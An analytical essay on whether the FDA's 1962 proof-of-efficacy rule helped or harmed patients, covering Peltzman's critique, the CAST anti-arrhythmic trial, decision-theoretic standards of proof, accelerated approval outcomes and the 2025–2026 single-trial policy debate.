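Anyone can use the result of a trial once it is known. If an independent laboratory tested drugs and sold the results to doctors, the doctors would soon share them with colleagues who had not paid. The laboratory could charge the drug companies instead, but then doctors would suspect that the companies had bought a good report. Peltzman set out this argument himself, in a footnote. He reasoned that if the FDA's certificate was worth more to buyers than it cost to obtain, demand for new drugs would rise after 1962 and companies would introduce more of them.

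Companies introduced far fewer, but, as Peltzman accepted, a fall in numbers does not by itself show that the law failed.

*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, extends the argument. Suppose one company spends $10 million on a careful trial and its rival spends $1 million on a sloppy one that nearly always gives a favorable result. If doctors can't tell the trials apart, the rival gets the same sales for a tenth of the money, and the careful company has a strong incentive to copy it. Cheap, weak trials then drive out good ones, and the average quality of new drugs falls. On this view, the FDA acts as a referee that decides in advance what counts as an acceptable trial.

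This argument is theoretical, with no estimate of how far quality would fall. It has some support from the years before 1962, when, by Seidman's account, much of the evidence companies sent to the FDA amounted to testimonials. The argument also implies a limit on the rule, because a referee who demands too much raises the cost of research and reduces the supply of new drugs. It therefore supports having a common standard but leaves open whether the FDA's is too strict.

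### What four years of sales can show

In 1975 the economists Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins published a comment on Peltzman's article in the same journal, and Peltzman replied. They disagreed about his demand curves and his assumption that buyers learn.

Peltzman's method counts money spent on a useless drug as a benefit if buyers never find the drug out, and his own figures show how much this could matter. They imply that Americans spent about $184.5 million a year on one year's pre-1962 new chemical entities, and he credited them with $51.9 million of consumer surplus on that spending. Suppose that a fraction *w* of the money went on drugs that did nothing, and that nobody ever noticed. Buyers then lost the whole price of those drugs, and the surplus on them was imaginary. Suppose also that the law got rid of all such drugs. The old system and the new one come out equal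 when:

51.9 × (1 − *w*) − 184.5 × *w* = 9.9

The right-hand side is Peltzman's yearly surplus, in millions of dollars, for the drugs that came after the amendments. The solution is about 0.18, so his result would reverse if more than about 18 percent of spending on new drugs before 1962 had gone to useless drugs that nobody recognized as useless. The threshold would be lower if some of those drugs had replaced working treatments, because patients would have lost their health as well as their money. It would be higher if the FDA had let some useless drugs through.

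Some evidence suggests the true figure was below 18 percent. The American Medical Association's reviewers rated only a tenth of pre-1962 drugs ineffective, though they counted drugs rather than dollars spent. Doctors were also gradually abandoning the doubtful drugs. But the reviewers could judge only from published studies, and if those were weak, both they and ordinary doctors could have been wrong. The official review of pre-1962 drugs is better evidence.

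Peltzman trusted buyers because he thought experts and patients want the same thing from a drug, and so would seldom disagree about drugs the way they do about cigarettes or rich food. They probably do want the same thing, but defenders of required proof object that patients can't tell whether they got it.

### Senator Nelson's hearings

The political argument was cruder. Nelson's subcommittee of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business heard testimony on five days in February and March 1973, published as *Development and marketing of prescription drugs* (1973). Seidman found that the subcommittee's staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute critics of the 1962 law, especially Friedman, and thought Peltzman's findings "dangerous".

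The FDA's witnesses argued that the number of important new drugs mattered, not the total, and that this number had been roughly steady for 22 years. If true, this would be a strong reply, but Peltzman later answered that the FDA's criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, also reports that most academic lists show a decline in important drugs.

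Nelson asked Henry Simmons, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, whether any significant foreign drug was unavailable in the United States and had no viable alternative there. Simmons knew of none that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology. The FDA counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only when the evidence was good enough for approval, so Simmons's answer excluded any useful drug that lacked such evidence. Any burden-of-proof rule will seem to reject no true claims if its defenders count only proven claims as true.

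Two British beta blockers, practolol and oxprenolol, were a reasonable test of Simmons's answer. American doctors had a third, propranolol, but it was unsuitable for some patients with asthma or heart failure who could have taken one of the British drugs. But Seidman notes that further side effects of the two drugs emerged after British doctors had begun using them.

When Peltzman testified, Nelson pressed him to name one significant drug that Americans lacked, and told him that his case collapsed without one. Peltzman mentioned the two beta blockers but declined to give a list. He said he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed as on those sold only abroad. He was right that nobody can name a drug that was never developed. But Nelson's demand was reasonable, because a claim about losses nobody can see is hard to check,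 and a few examples would have made it easier to believe.

The subcommittee's better objection was that sales can't measure medical value. Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. Peltzman replied that he did not equate sales with medical value, but that a new drug that was a real advance ought to sell more than the average drug. This is reasonable for drugs whose benefits are easy to see but doubtful for the rest.

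One congressional staff member told Seidman that approving a new drug meant putting "another killer drug in the hands of doctors who will misuse it". Seidman thought this was an odd defense of the 1962 law, because it implies the government should regulate doctors, which the law hardly does.

Another objection came from the economist Stanley Lebergott, who told the subcommittee that thalidomide had frightened patients, doctors and companies so badly that fewer adventurous drugs would have gone into testing even if the FDA had done nothing. He also described the choice more evenly than most witnesses did, as one between two sets of deaths and illnesses.

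The FDA said that it could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, and then declared, without offering any measurement, that the benefits of its system far outweighed the risks. It also claimed that Americans were missing nothing, but at a Senate hearing in September 1974, Richard Crout, by then director of the Bureau of Drugs, said that the agency would modify that statement. He said that some of the drugs available only abroad offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and that a lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards. He still opposed repeal. His position was much stronger than the FDA's in 1973 because he acknowledged the lag and held that the standards were worth it.

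### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best evidence that experience can mislead doctors came later, from drugs for people who had survived heart attacks. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why doctors used them. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping, so it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would prevent sudden death. Flecainide and encainide did suppress them, and doctors could see this on a patient's heart tracing.

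The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether patients lived longer. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, they left out patients who had long or very fast runs of abnormal beats.

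They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. Patients on the drugs had died at about 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data, ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so even at the low end the death rate was 60 percent higher on the drugs. For deaths from abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, the ratio was 3.6. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* lists moricizine as a third drug in the trial. The investigators kept testing it against placebo in a second trial, CAST II, which they also stopped early because more patients were dying on the drug.

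Doctors could have missed an effect of that size. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 100 such patients die within ten months without the drug and 7.5 in 100 die with it. A doctor with twenty patients on the drug would expect one or two deaths, and would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing none. He would see the extra beats disappear from the tracings. If a patient died, the heart attack would be the obvious explanation. He would also have no untreated group for comparison, because he would have given the drug to everyone he thought needed it.

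A small trial could mislead in the same way. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial that gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. After six weeks, 9 patients on the drug had died, against 1 on placebo. The researchers could record heart rhythms only in survivors who were still available, and they found severe disturbances in 2 of 24 on the drug, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. They concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

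*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from the early 1980s had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and describes CAST as a response to those data. But before the trial, nobody knew whether the drugs prevented more deaths than they caused.

The FDA had approved these drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* dates flecainide's approval to 1985 and *Flecainide How and When* to 1984, and both give the approved use as sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous run of rapid beats. The proof-of-efficacy requirement had been in force for more than twenty years by then. A sponsor had to show that its drug had the effect claimed on the label, and an effect on heart rhythm could satisfy that. It did not have to show that heart-attack survivors lived longer, so doctors who prescribed the drugs to extend those patients'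 lives were relying on a claim that no sponsor had proved.

CAST strongly supports the premise behind the 1962 rule, that doctors can use a drug for years without noticing that it is killing their patients, but it does not show that the rule saved lives. It also weakens Peltzman's learning assumption, at least for drugs whose main effect is to raise or lower a risk that patients already face. And it suggests that a burden-of-proof rule can fail by requiring proof of the wrong thing. Requiring evidence about deaths would have caught the problem, but the larger, slower trials would have worsened both the delays and the loss of new drugs.

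*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the view of the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees the episode as a massive case of sponsorship bias, in which the industry's money shaped what doctors believed. Defenders of required proof can also use this reading as a reason not to leave evidence to manufacturers, but the episode happened under the FDA's supervision.

### A ban, or a test and a label

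Both of the defenders' main arguments support making companies run proper trials, but it is less clear that they justify keeping a drug off the market until the trials are finished. Congress could have let companies sell a safe but unproven drug with a label saying that nobody had shown it to work, and required them to test it within a set time.

If proof weren't required before sale, the trial might never get done. A company already selling its drug has little to gain from a study that might end its sales, while one that can't sell without proof has a strong reason to finish its trial quickly. Defenders of the requirement might add that patients won't risk a placebo when they can get the drug from any doctor. CAST is a counterexample, since the investigators enrolled nearly 1,500 people while flecainide was on sale. But one trial of a common condition doesn't show that a regulator could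 count on such trials for every drug.

Another worry is that doctors would ignore the label. *Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence?* compared the effects of marketing and randomized trials on the sales of four competing drugs. Both affected sales, but marketing had the larger effect. The economist Gary Becker, excerpted in *Quotations*, was more hopeful. He accepted that some sick people would try ineffective treatments under a looser rule, but argued in 2004 that they could easily find far more reliable health information than when Congress passed the amendments.

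What happened after CAST partly supports Becker. The FDA left flecainide on the market but added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the label. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that doctors turned away from the whole class of drugs for decades. If anything, they overreacted. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* criticizes treatment guidelines for extending the warning to kinds of heart disease that CAST had not studied, and to a related drug, propafenone, that it had not tested. Some patients switched to alternatives with serious side effects of their own.

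Keeping flecainide on sale after CAST probably helped some other patients, for whom a complete ban would have been a false rejection. The FDA later approved it for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes more than 25 years of good safety results in carefully chosen patients. One study it cites compared 236 people taking the drug for rhythm disorders that start above the ventricles with 154 patients at a Duke University clinic and found no significant difference in survival over six years. That comparison is weak evidence because the patients weren't randomly assigned and a real difference could easily go undetected in groups of that size.

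This record shows that a label can change prescribing when it reports a definite and alarming result. The label on an untested drug could carry only a notice that nobody knows whether the drug works, and doctors might heed it much less. The defenders' case for a ban is therefore strongest where a useless drug could displace a good treatment and where the company would not otherwise run the trial. It is weakest for patients who have no other treatment.

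Replacing the ban with compulsory testing would also help innovation less than critics might hope. Patients would get new drugs sooner, but companies would still have to pay for the trials and the paperwork, which was growing fast, so they might still abandon a drug they expected to sell little of. Seidman cites Parke-Davis, which sent the FDA 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968.

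In the 1970s Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits proposed a compromise they called conditional release. Once a company had reasonably established that a drug was safe, doctors approved by the government could prescribe it for approved uses while the company collected evidence on whether it worked. Seidman doubted that this would settle much, because officials would still have to weigh each drug's risks against its benefits and would go on disagreeing about the answer.

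## The case for matching the standard of proof to the cost of each error

Critics and defenders of the 1962 rule mostly argue about whether its standard of proof was too strict. A third position holds that any single standard will be too strict for some drugs and too lax for others. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug, but may lose months or years of life if the FDA keeps a good one from her. For a patient with a mild rash, a wrong approval is the more harmful error. On this view, the FDA should demand more proof where a wrong approval would do more harm, and less where a wrong refusal would.

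### Where to set the bar

Suppose that accepting a false claim costs L, that rejecting a true one costs B, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the claim is true with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × B. Accepting is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × L < p × B

which rearranges to:

p > L / (L + B)

The standard of proof should depend only on the ratio between the cost of accepting a false claim and the cost of rejecting a true one. If the two costs are equal, the regulator should accept any claim that is more likely true than false. Nothing in the derivation is specific to drugs, so it would apply equally well to a debater's claim in AI debate.

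In a hypothetical example, a useless drug for a fatal disease with no treatment takes the equivalent of one month of healthy life from each patient through side effects, and a working drug adds twelve months. The threshold for approval is 1/13, so the FDA should approve a drug with only an 8 percent chance of working. For a rash that clears up by itself, suppose a useless drug takes two days of health from each patient on average, almost all of it through rare severe reactions, and a working drug spares them discomfort equivalent to a fifth of a day of health. The threshold is then 2/2.2, or 91 percent.

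The threshold can be high even for a fatal disease. Suppose doctors already have a treatment that gives those dying patients ten extra months. A patient who takes a useless new drug instead loses those ten months, plus a month to side effects, so L is 11. A new drug that works adds only two months to what she could already have, so B is 2. The threshold rises from 8 percent to 85 percent. The argument for a loose standard is therefore about patients who have no other treatment.

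### How a trial trades one error for the other

A regulator does not know p. She sees only the result of a trial, and she decides in advance how good that result must be. The significance level is the chance that a useless drug passes by luck. It is usually 2.5 percent, which lets through about one in forty useless drugs.

If a drug's average benefit is one-eighth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients' results vary, a trial with 1,150 patients on the drug and 1,150 on placebo has a 15 percent chance of rejecting it at the 2.5 percent level. If the regulator loosens the level to 10 percent without adding patients, she rejects only 4 percent of such drugs but passes four times as many useless ones. If she tightens it to 0.5 percent, she rejects about a third of the working ones. To reject fewer working drugs without passing more useless ones, she has to require a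 larger trial. Cutting false rejections to 5 percent while keeping the 2.5 percent level takes 1,664 patients in each group, about 45 percent more.

The chance that an approved drug is useless depends on the share of drugs in trials that work, as well as on the significance level. In a trial large enough to catch 90 percent of working drugs, a result that only just passes at the 2.5 percent level is about three times as likely from a working drug as from a useless one. If half of all candidate drugs work, a drug with that result has a 75 percent chance of working. If one in ten works, the chance is 25 percent. The same trial result can therefore put the chance that a drug works above or below L/(L+B).

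### The best level for each disease

Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and two colleagues applied this reasoning to real diseases in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). They looked for the trial design that does patients the least expected harm, an approach called Bayesian decision analysis. An earlier working paper with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the method in full.

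They calculated both costs from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. They measured the cost of rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they added the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighting each year by how bad the disability was (0.005 for mild anemia, 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication), and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or had died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For the cost of accepting a useless drug, they applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07, which they used for every disease.

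They also counted harm during the trial. Patients in the treatment group may be taking a useless and toxic drug, and each extra patient delays a good drug for everybody else. They assumed that this delay loses 0.004 percent of a good drug's value for each patient added to a group, so a trial with 1,000 in each group loses 4 percent. They also assumed that half of all candidate drugs work.

For a trial of a given size, their best cut-off is:

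cut-off = d/2 − ln(B/L)/d

Here d is the average test result for a working drug, and the average for a useless drug is zero. If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off lies halfway between these averages. If rejecting a good drug costs more, the cut-off moves down toward zero. This is the L/(L+B) rule expressed as a test result, because a drug that lands exactly on the cut-off has probability L/(L+B) of working. For pancreatic cancer, d is 2.83 and B is about ten times L, which puts the cut-off at about 0.6, against the usual 1.96. They then searched for the trial size with the lowest total cost.

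The table gives some of their results, with L/(L+B) worked out from their severity scores.

| Disease | Severity (B) | L/(L+B) | Best significance level | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% | 1,845 |
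| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 41% | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 64% | 1.1% | 2,447 |

Of the 25 leading causes of death examined, 20 had a best significance level above 2.5 percent and five had one below it. The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

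The ordering of the diseases is more believable than the numbers. By setting B equal to the whole burden of the disease, the analysis treats a working drug as a cure, yet it also assumes that the drug's effect is small. If a working drug instead relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same equations would give a best significance level of just under 4 percent, not far from the usual one.

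The assumption that half of candidate drugs work matters as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it to 60 percent would move the best significance level for pancreatic cancer from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. At that level, the cut-off is slightly below zero, so the FDA would approve a drug even if its patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. By the same equations, lowering the assumption to 10 percent brings the best level down to just under 4 percent.

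The model also leaves out money. It counts only harms to health, so it understates the burden of a trial with 2,400 patients in each group. A sponsor might drop the drug rather than pay for such a trial, and the model has no term for that loss. The severity score is also an average over everyone with the disease, and most men with prostate cancer are not about to die of it. For a man with advanced prostate cancer, the harms from wrongly approving or rejecting a drug are much closer to those for a patient with pancreatic cancer.

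### Approving a drug for some patients first

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, questions the assumption behind the threshold that the regulator must say yes or no. In his slides for *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, he observes that a small fraction of patients can get a new drug before approval and essentially anyone can afterwards, which is why people fight so hard over the date. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski 2007) suggests letting the company sell a limited amount while long trials continue. The FDA would raise the limit as the evidence improved and make a final decision once it had enough.

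His rule for the size of the limit does not need a probability that the drug works. It uses regret, the difference between how things turned out and how they would have turned out under the best decision. In the simplest case, the FDA lets a fraction f of patients have the drug. If the drug is good, the patients without it lose B each, for an average regret of (1 − f) × B. If it is bad, the patients who take it lose L each, for an average regret of f × L. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

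f = B / (L + B)

This share is one minus the approval threshold. With the invented numbers above, the new drug would go to 92 percent of the dying patients who have no other treatment and 9 percent of the patients with a rash. If the two errors were equally harmful, half the patients would get the drug, and the worst possible regret would be half what it is when the drug is approved or rejected for everyone.

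Manski also worries about what trials measure, because companies run short trials and rely on surrogate outcomes, early signs that stand in for the result patients care about. Anti-arrhythmic drugs passed such a test before CAST. In a policy version of *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2009) argues that a gradual approval process would give companies a reason to run longer studies. This might limit disasters like Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

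Manski's rule applies while nobody knows whether a drug is beneficial or harmful, so it isn't undermined by the Healthcare Economist blog's objection that rationing a beneficial drug is hard to justify and that nobody should sell a harmful one. The blog's practical objections are better. Insurers might refuse to pay until full approval, and longer trials would make development even more expensive. Someone would also have to decide which patients get the limited supply. An FDA lottery would produce evidence as the scheme ran, because the patients who lost would form a control group, but letting doctors or wealthy patients decide would produce very little.

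### Accelerated approval and what became of it

The United States has applied a version of this approach since 1992, when the FDA created accelerated approval in response to patients' demands for flexibility. It covers drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, particularly where no good treatment exists. The sponsor can rely on a surrogate endpoint that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

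Cancer drugs account for more than 80 percent of recent accelerated approvals, and the initial evidence for them is often thin. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The main evidence for 86 of them was how many patients' tumours shrank. The trials for 70 had no control group, and the median trial had 143 patients.

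Two other studies have tracked the outcomes of such approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers those from 2012 to 2020. *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits* (Hayes, 2024) describes an analysis by Harvard researchers of approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up.

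| | Approval years | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Proven to lengthen life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 166 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 34 of the 102 converted |
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 27 of all 90 |
| Hayes | 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 14 of the 29 converted |

In each group the FDA converted about three-quarters of the approvals it had decided on. But conversion is a weaker test than it appears, because the confirmatory trial may use a surrogate too. Naci and colleagues found that 26 of their 51 converted approvals rested on surrogates, and that 15 of those 26 had shown no gain in survival. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) found a survival benefit in 25 of 77 confirmatory trials at conversion, and for only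 seven more drugs over a median of five further years. Survival is a demanding test, though, and six of the 29 converted approvals in the Harvard analysis were for drugs that improved patients' quality of life but not their survival.

Someone who accepts the L/(L+B) rule could be content with these figures. If the threshold for an untreatable cancer is around 9 percent, a programme in which nearly a third of the drugs prove to lengthen life is well above it. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of that gain, so a stricter rule that delayed those three would have lost most of the benefit.

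The harm and expense were large too. About 30,000 of the 179,000 patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew, and four of the 90 approvals shortened lives on average. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 for each year of life gained, above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. Part of that spending is profit for the companies, not a loss to society, so the total overstates L for society. But it is still a cost to Medicare, which could have bought other care with the money.

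Slow confirmation is harder to defend. In 21 of the 102 converted cases, the sponsor had not started the confirmatory trial when the FDA approved the drug. Conversion took a median of 5.6 years in those cases, compared with 2.8 years when the trial was under way. Drugs that lengthened life were converted in about 2.2 years, and the rest in 3.7. Weaker drugs therefore stay provisional longer, as one would expect if companies hurry the trials they expect to succeed. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that confirmatory trials begin before approval. By August 2025, 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadlines, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

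A company can also avoid the duty to run a confirmatory trial by getting regular approval instead of accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals for new uses of existing drugs, and that these were also based on surrogates.

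### The FDA's standard in 2025 and 2026

The FDA long read the 1962 phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations" as requiring at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and it did so increasingly often. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval has been one.

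In September 2025 the FDA announced principles for approving drugs for very rare diseases. An adviser to a patients' organisation, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, dismissed them as restating what the agency already did. In November the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to individual patients. Troutman's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the draft guidance to 23 February 2026.

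The biggest announcement came that same month in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). One adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default for new products. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Confirmatory evidence could include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, or results from related drugs. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism was vague, or if the first trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome or had some other flaw.

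They acknowledged that if companies tested only inert substances, 250 in 10,000 would pass one trial and 6 would pass two. But they argued that companies no longer test inert substances, because laboratory science now weeds out hopeless candidates first. The case for one trial therefore depends on how many candidates work. Suppose each trial catches 90 percent of working drugs. If half of candidates work, about 3 percent of drugs approved under a one-trial rule are useless. If one in ten works, 20 percent are, and a second trial would cut that to under 1 percent. But requiring a good drug to pass twice also raises the chance of rejecting it from 10 percent to 19 percent.

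Prasad and Makary also denied that they were relaxing the standard, arguing that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. That is true, but the FDA could have asked for two good ones. Their default is also not quite the third position, because they make the need for a second trial depend on the quality of the evidence and don't mention how much patients stand to lose. A drug for hay fever therefore gets the same default as a drug for pancreatic cancer.

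It is doubtful whether the default ever became policy. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced it. The two men who announced it have since left the agency. The acting commissioner wrote that an earlier article by the two men "did not communicate FDA policy", and referred readers to the agency's guidance database. By the summer of 2026 the FDA had issued a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence. According to *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance For Drugs* (Mondaq, 2026), the draft keeps the option of one trial plus confirmatory evidence but does not explicitly endorse it as a default. The draft was open for comment until 22 September and leaves much to the judgment of each review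 division.

### Who sets the costs

A flexible standard of proof is open to pressure. Worst Pills, Best Pills, the drug-safety newsletter of the consumer group Public Citizen, wants the FDA to apply rigorous and consistent standards to every product instead of choosing according to "political, personal and scientific whims". Most of the pressure is likely to be for a lower standard, because sponsors have money at stake and patients with a fatal disease can organise, as people with AIDS did, while the future users of a useless drug cannot.

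The FDA's use of discretion can look unpredictable from outside. In February 2026, as European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* recounts, the agency refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the trial had compared it with an inadequate alternative. Moderna replied that the agency had discussed and agreed to the study beforehand. A week later the FDA agreed to review the vaccine if Moderna ran a further study in older adults. The reversal may have been sensible, but the agency had published no rule that anyone could check it against.

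Montazerhodjat and Lo answer that their method would make discretion easier to monitor. A board of patients, doctors, companies and officials would estimate the cost of each error, and the FDA would publish the estimates and the calculation. The board would only advise, so no single party could control the decision. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alternative is a fixed standard, because the FDA already varied its requirements by disease when two trials were nominally the norm. Stating a reason for each exception would be an improvement.

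The reply is less convincing about the formula's inputs. A lobbyist who could not change the formula could still argue about how likely a drug for pancreatic cancer is to work, and raising that estimate from 50 to 60 percent nearly doubles the chance that an ineffective drug is approved.

A looser significance level would also change which drugs companies submit. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. At the 2.5 percent level, a company testing worthless compounds would need 40 trials on average to get one approved, costing at least $1.2 billion. At 27.9 percent it would need between three and four, costing a little over $100 million if each trial cost $30 million. Lo and his colleagues assume that the share of candidates that work is the same at every level, but a looser level would lower that share by giving companies much more reason to test weak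 candidates. The FDA could limit this by setting the level for a disease before sponsors choose their compounds, and by lowering it again if too many approved drugs failed their confirmatory trials, which would require those trials to finish on time.

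## How much of the fall in new drugs the 1962 rule caused

Peltzman attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the 1962 amendments. If companies were running out of discoveries anyway, or if thalidomide had made them more cautious, he overstated how much the law harmed patients. Loosening it would then bring back fewer drugs than its critics expect, because only the drugs the law was keeping out could return.

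### How far the numbers fell

The size of the fall depends on whose count is used. Grabowski and colleagues' 1978 study used the lists of Paul de Haen, Inc., a firm that tracked new products. The lists show 233 NCEs in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71, a fall of two-thirds. The FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* gives 106, 72 and 62 for the same periods, a fall of about two-fifths. The agency seems to have counted more narrowly, since its series drops from 32 in 1950, the last year it relied on de Haen, to 10 in 1951, the first year it used its own records.

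The FDA's count also recovered, averaging 21 new drugs a year in 1974–78, the same as in 1957–61, although companies still had to prove efficacy. But companies were by then spending far more on research to get the same number of drugs, so the recovery doesn't show that the rule had become harmless.

The decline began before the law. Peltzman's figures fall from 63 NCEs in 1959 to 27 in 1962, and the FDA's from 26 to 16. The FDA's 1962 figure covers the fiscal year ending in June, and Kennedy signed the amendments that October. Applications of all kinds fell from 606 in 1955 to 282 in 1962. Wardell and Lasagna found in *Regulation and Drug Development* that combinations and duplicates of existing drugs were already declining in the late 1950s, but that most of the fall in NCEs came after 1962. *Lost medicines* (2019) catalogues more than 1,600 medicines sold before the law and describes an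 industry that was already mature and beginning to shrink.

Peltzman treated 1962 as the bottom of an ordinary cycle. His averages for the years before and after the law differ by about 25 drugs a year. If 27 drugs a year was instead the industry's new normal level, only 11 drugs of that difference (the drop from 27 to 16), or 43 percent, came after the law, and other causes could account for part of it. The law might also be responsible for some of the earlier decline, because Kefauver opened his hearings in 1959, and companies and FDA officials may have grown more careful before Congress acted.

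### The other suspects

Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the 1970s, told Congress that the industry had used up its best opportunities. The previous generation had produced antibiotics, tranquilizers, diuretics and drugs for high blood pressure, often with many similar products in each group, so a new drug was less likely to improve on what doctors already had. He pointed out that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany. Skeptics replied that governments were spending heavily on basic medical research, which should have produced new ideas.

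Thalidomide could have reduced innovation without any new law, as Lebergott had argued to Nelson's subcommittee. Another possible cause was progress in safety testing. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that tests for poisoning and birth defects had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have adopted them anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The economist Martin Baily used only American data to try to separate the effect of the 1962 amendments from that of dwindling research opportunities. He related the number of new drugs per research dollar to whether the amendments were in force and how many drugs had appeared in recent years. With data to 1969, both seemed to matter, and the amendments appeared to have multiplied the cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues reran his equation with five more years of data, the effect of past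 discoveries shrank almost to nothing, and the apparent effect of the amendments grew to a nearly tenfold increase in cost.

That is more than the whole rise in cost they found in America between 1960–61 and 1970–74. Baily's equation represents the law with a variable that switches on in 1962 and stays on, so its estimate of the law's effect tends to include anything else that got worse afterwards. Peltzman's forecast has the same flaw.

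### Britain as a control

Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared America with Britain, which had a similar industry but a different law. British companies also did a great deal of research, had access to the same science, and had lived through thalidomide, which had been sold in Britain. But Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Any fall in British research productivity before then would roughly measure the effect of exhausted opportunities, caution and better safety tests, and the extra fall in America would be the effect of the 1962 amendments.

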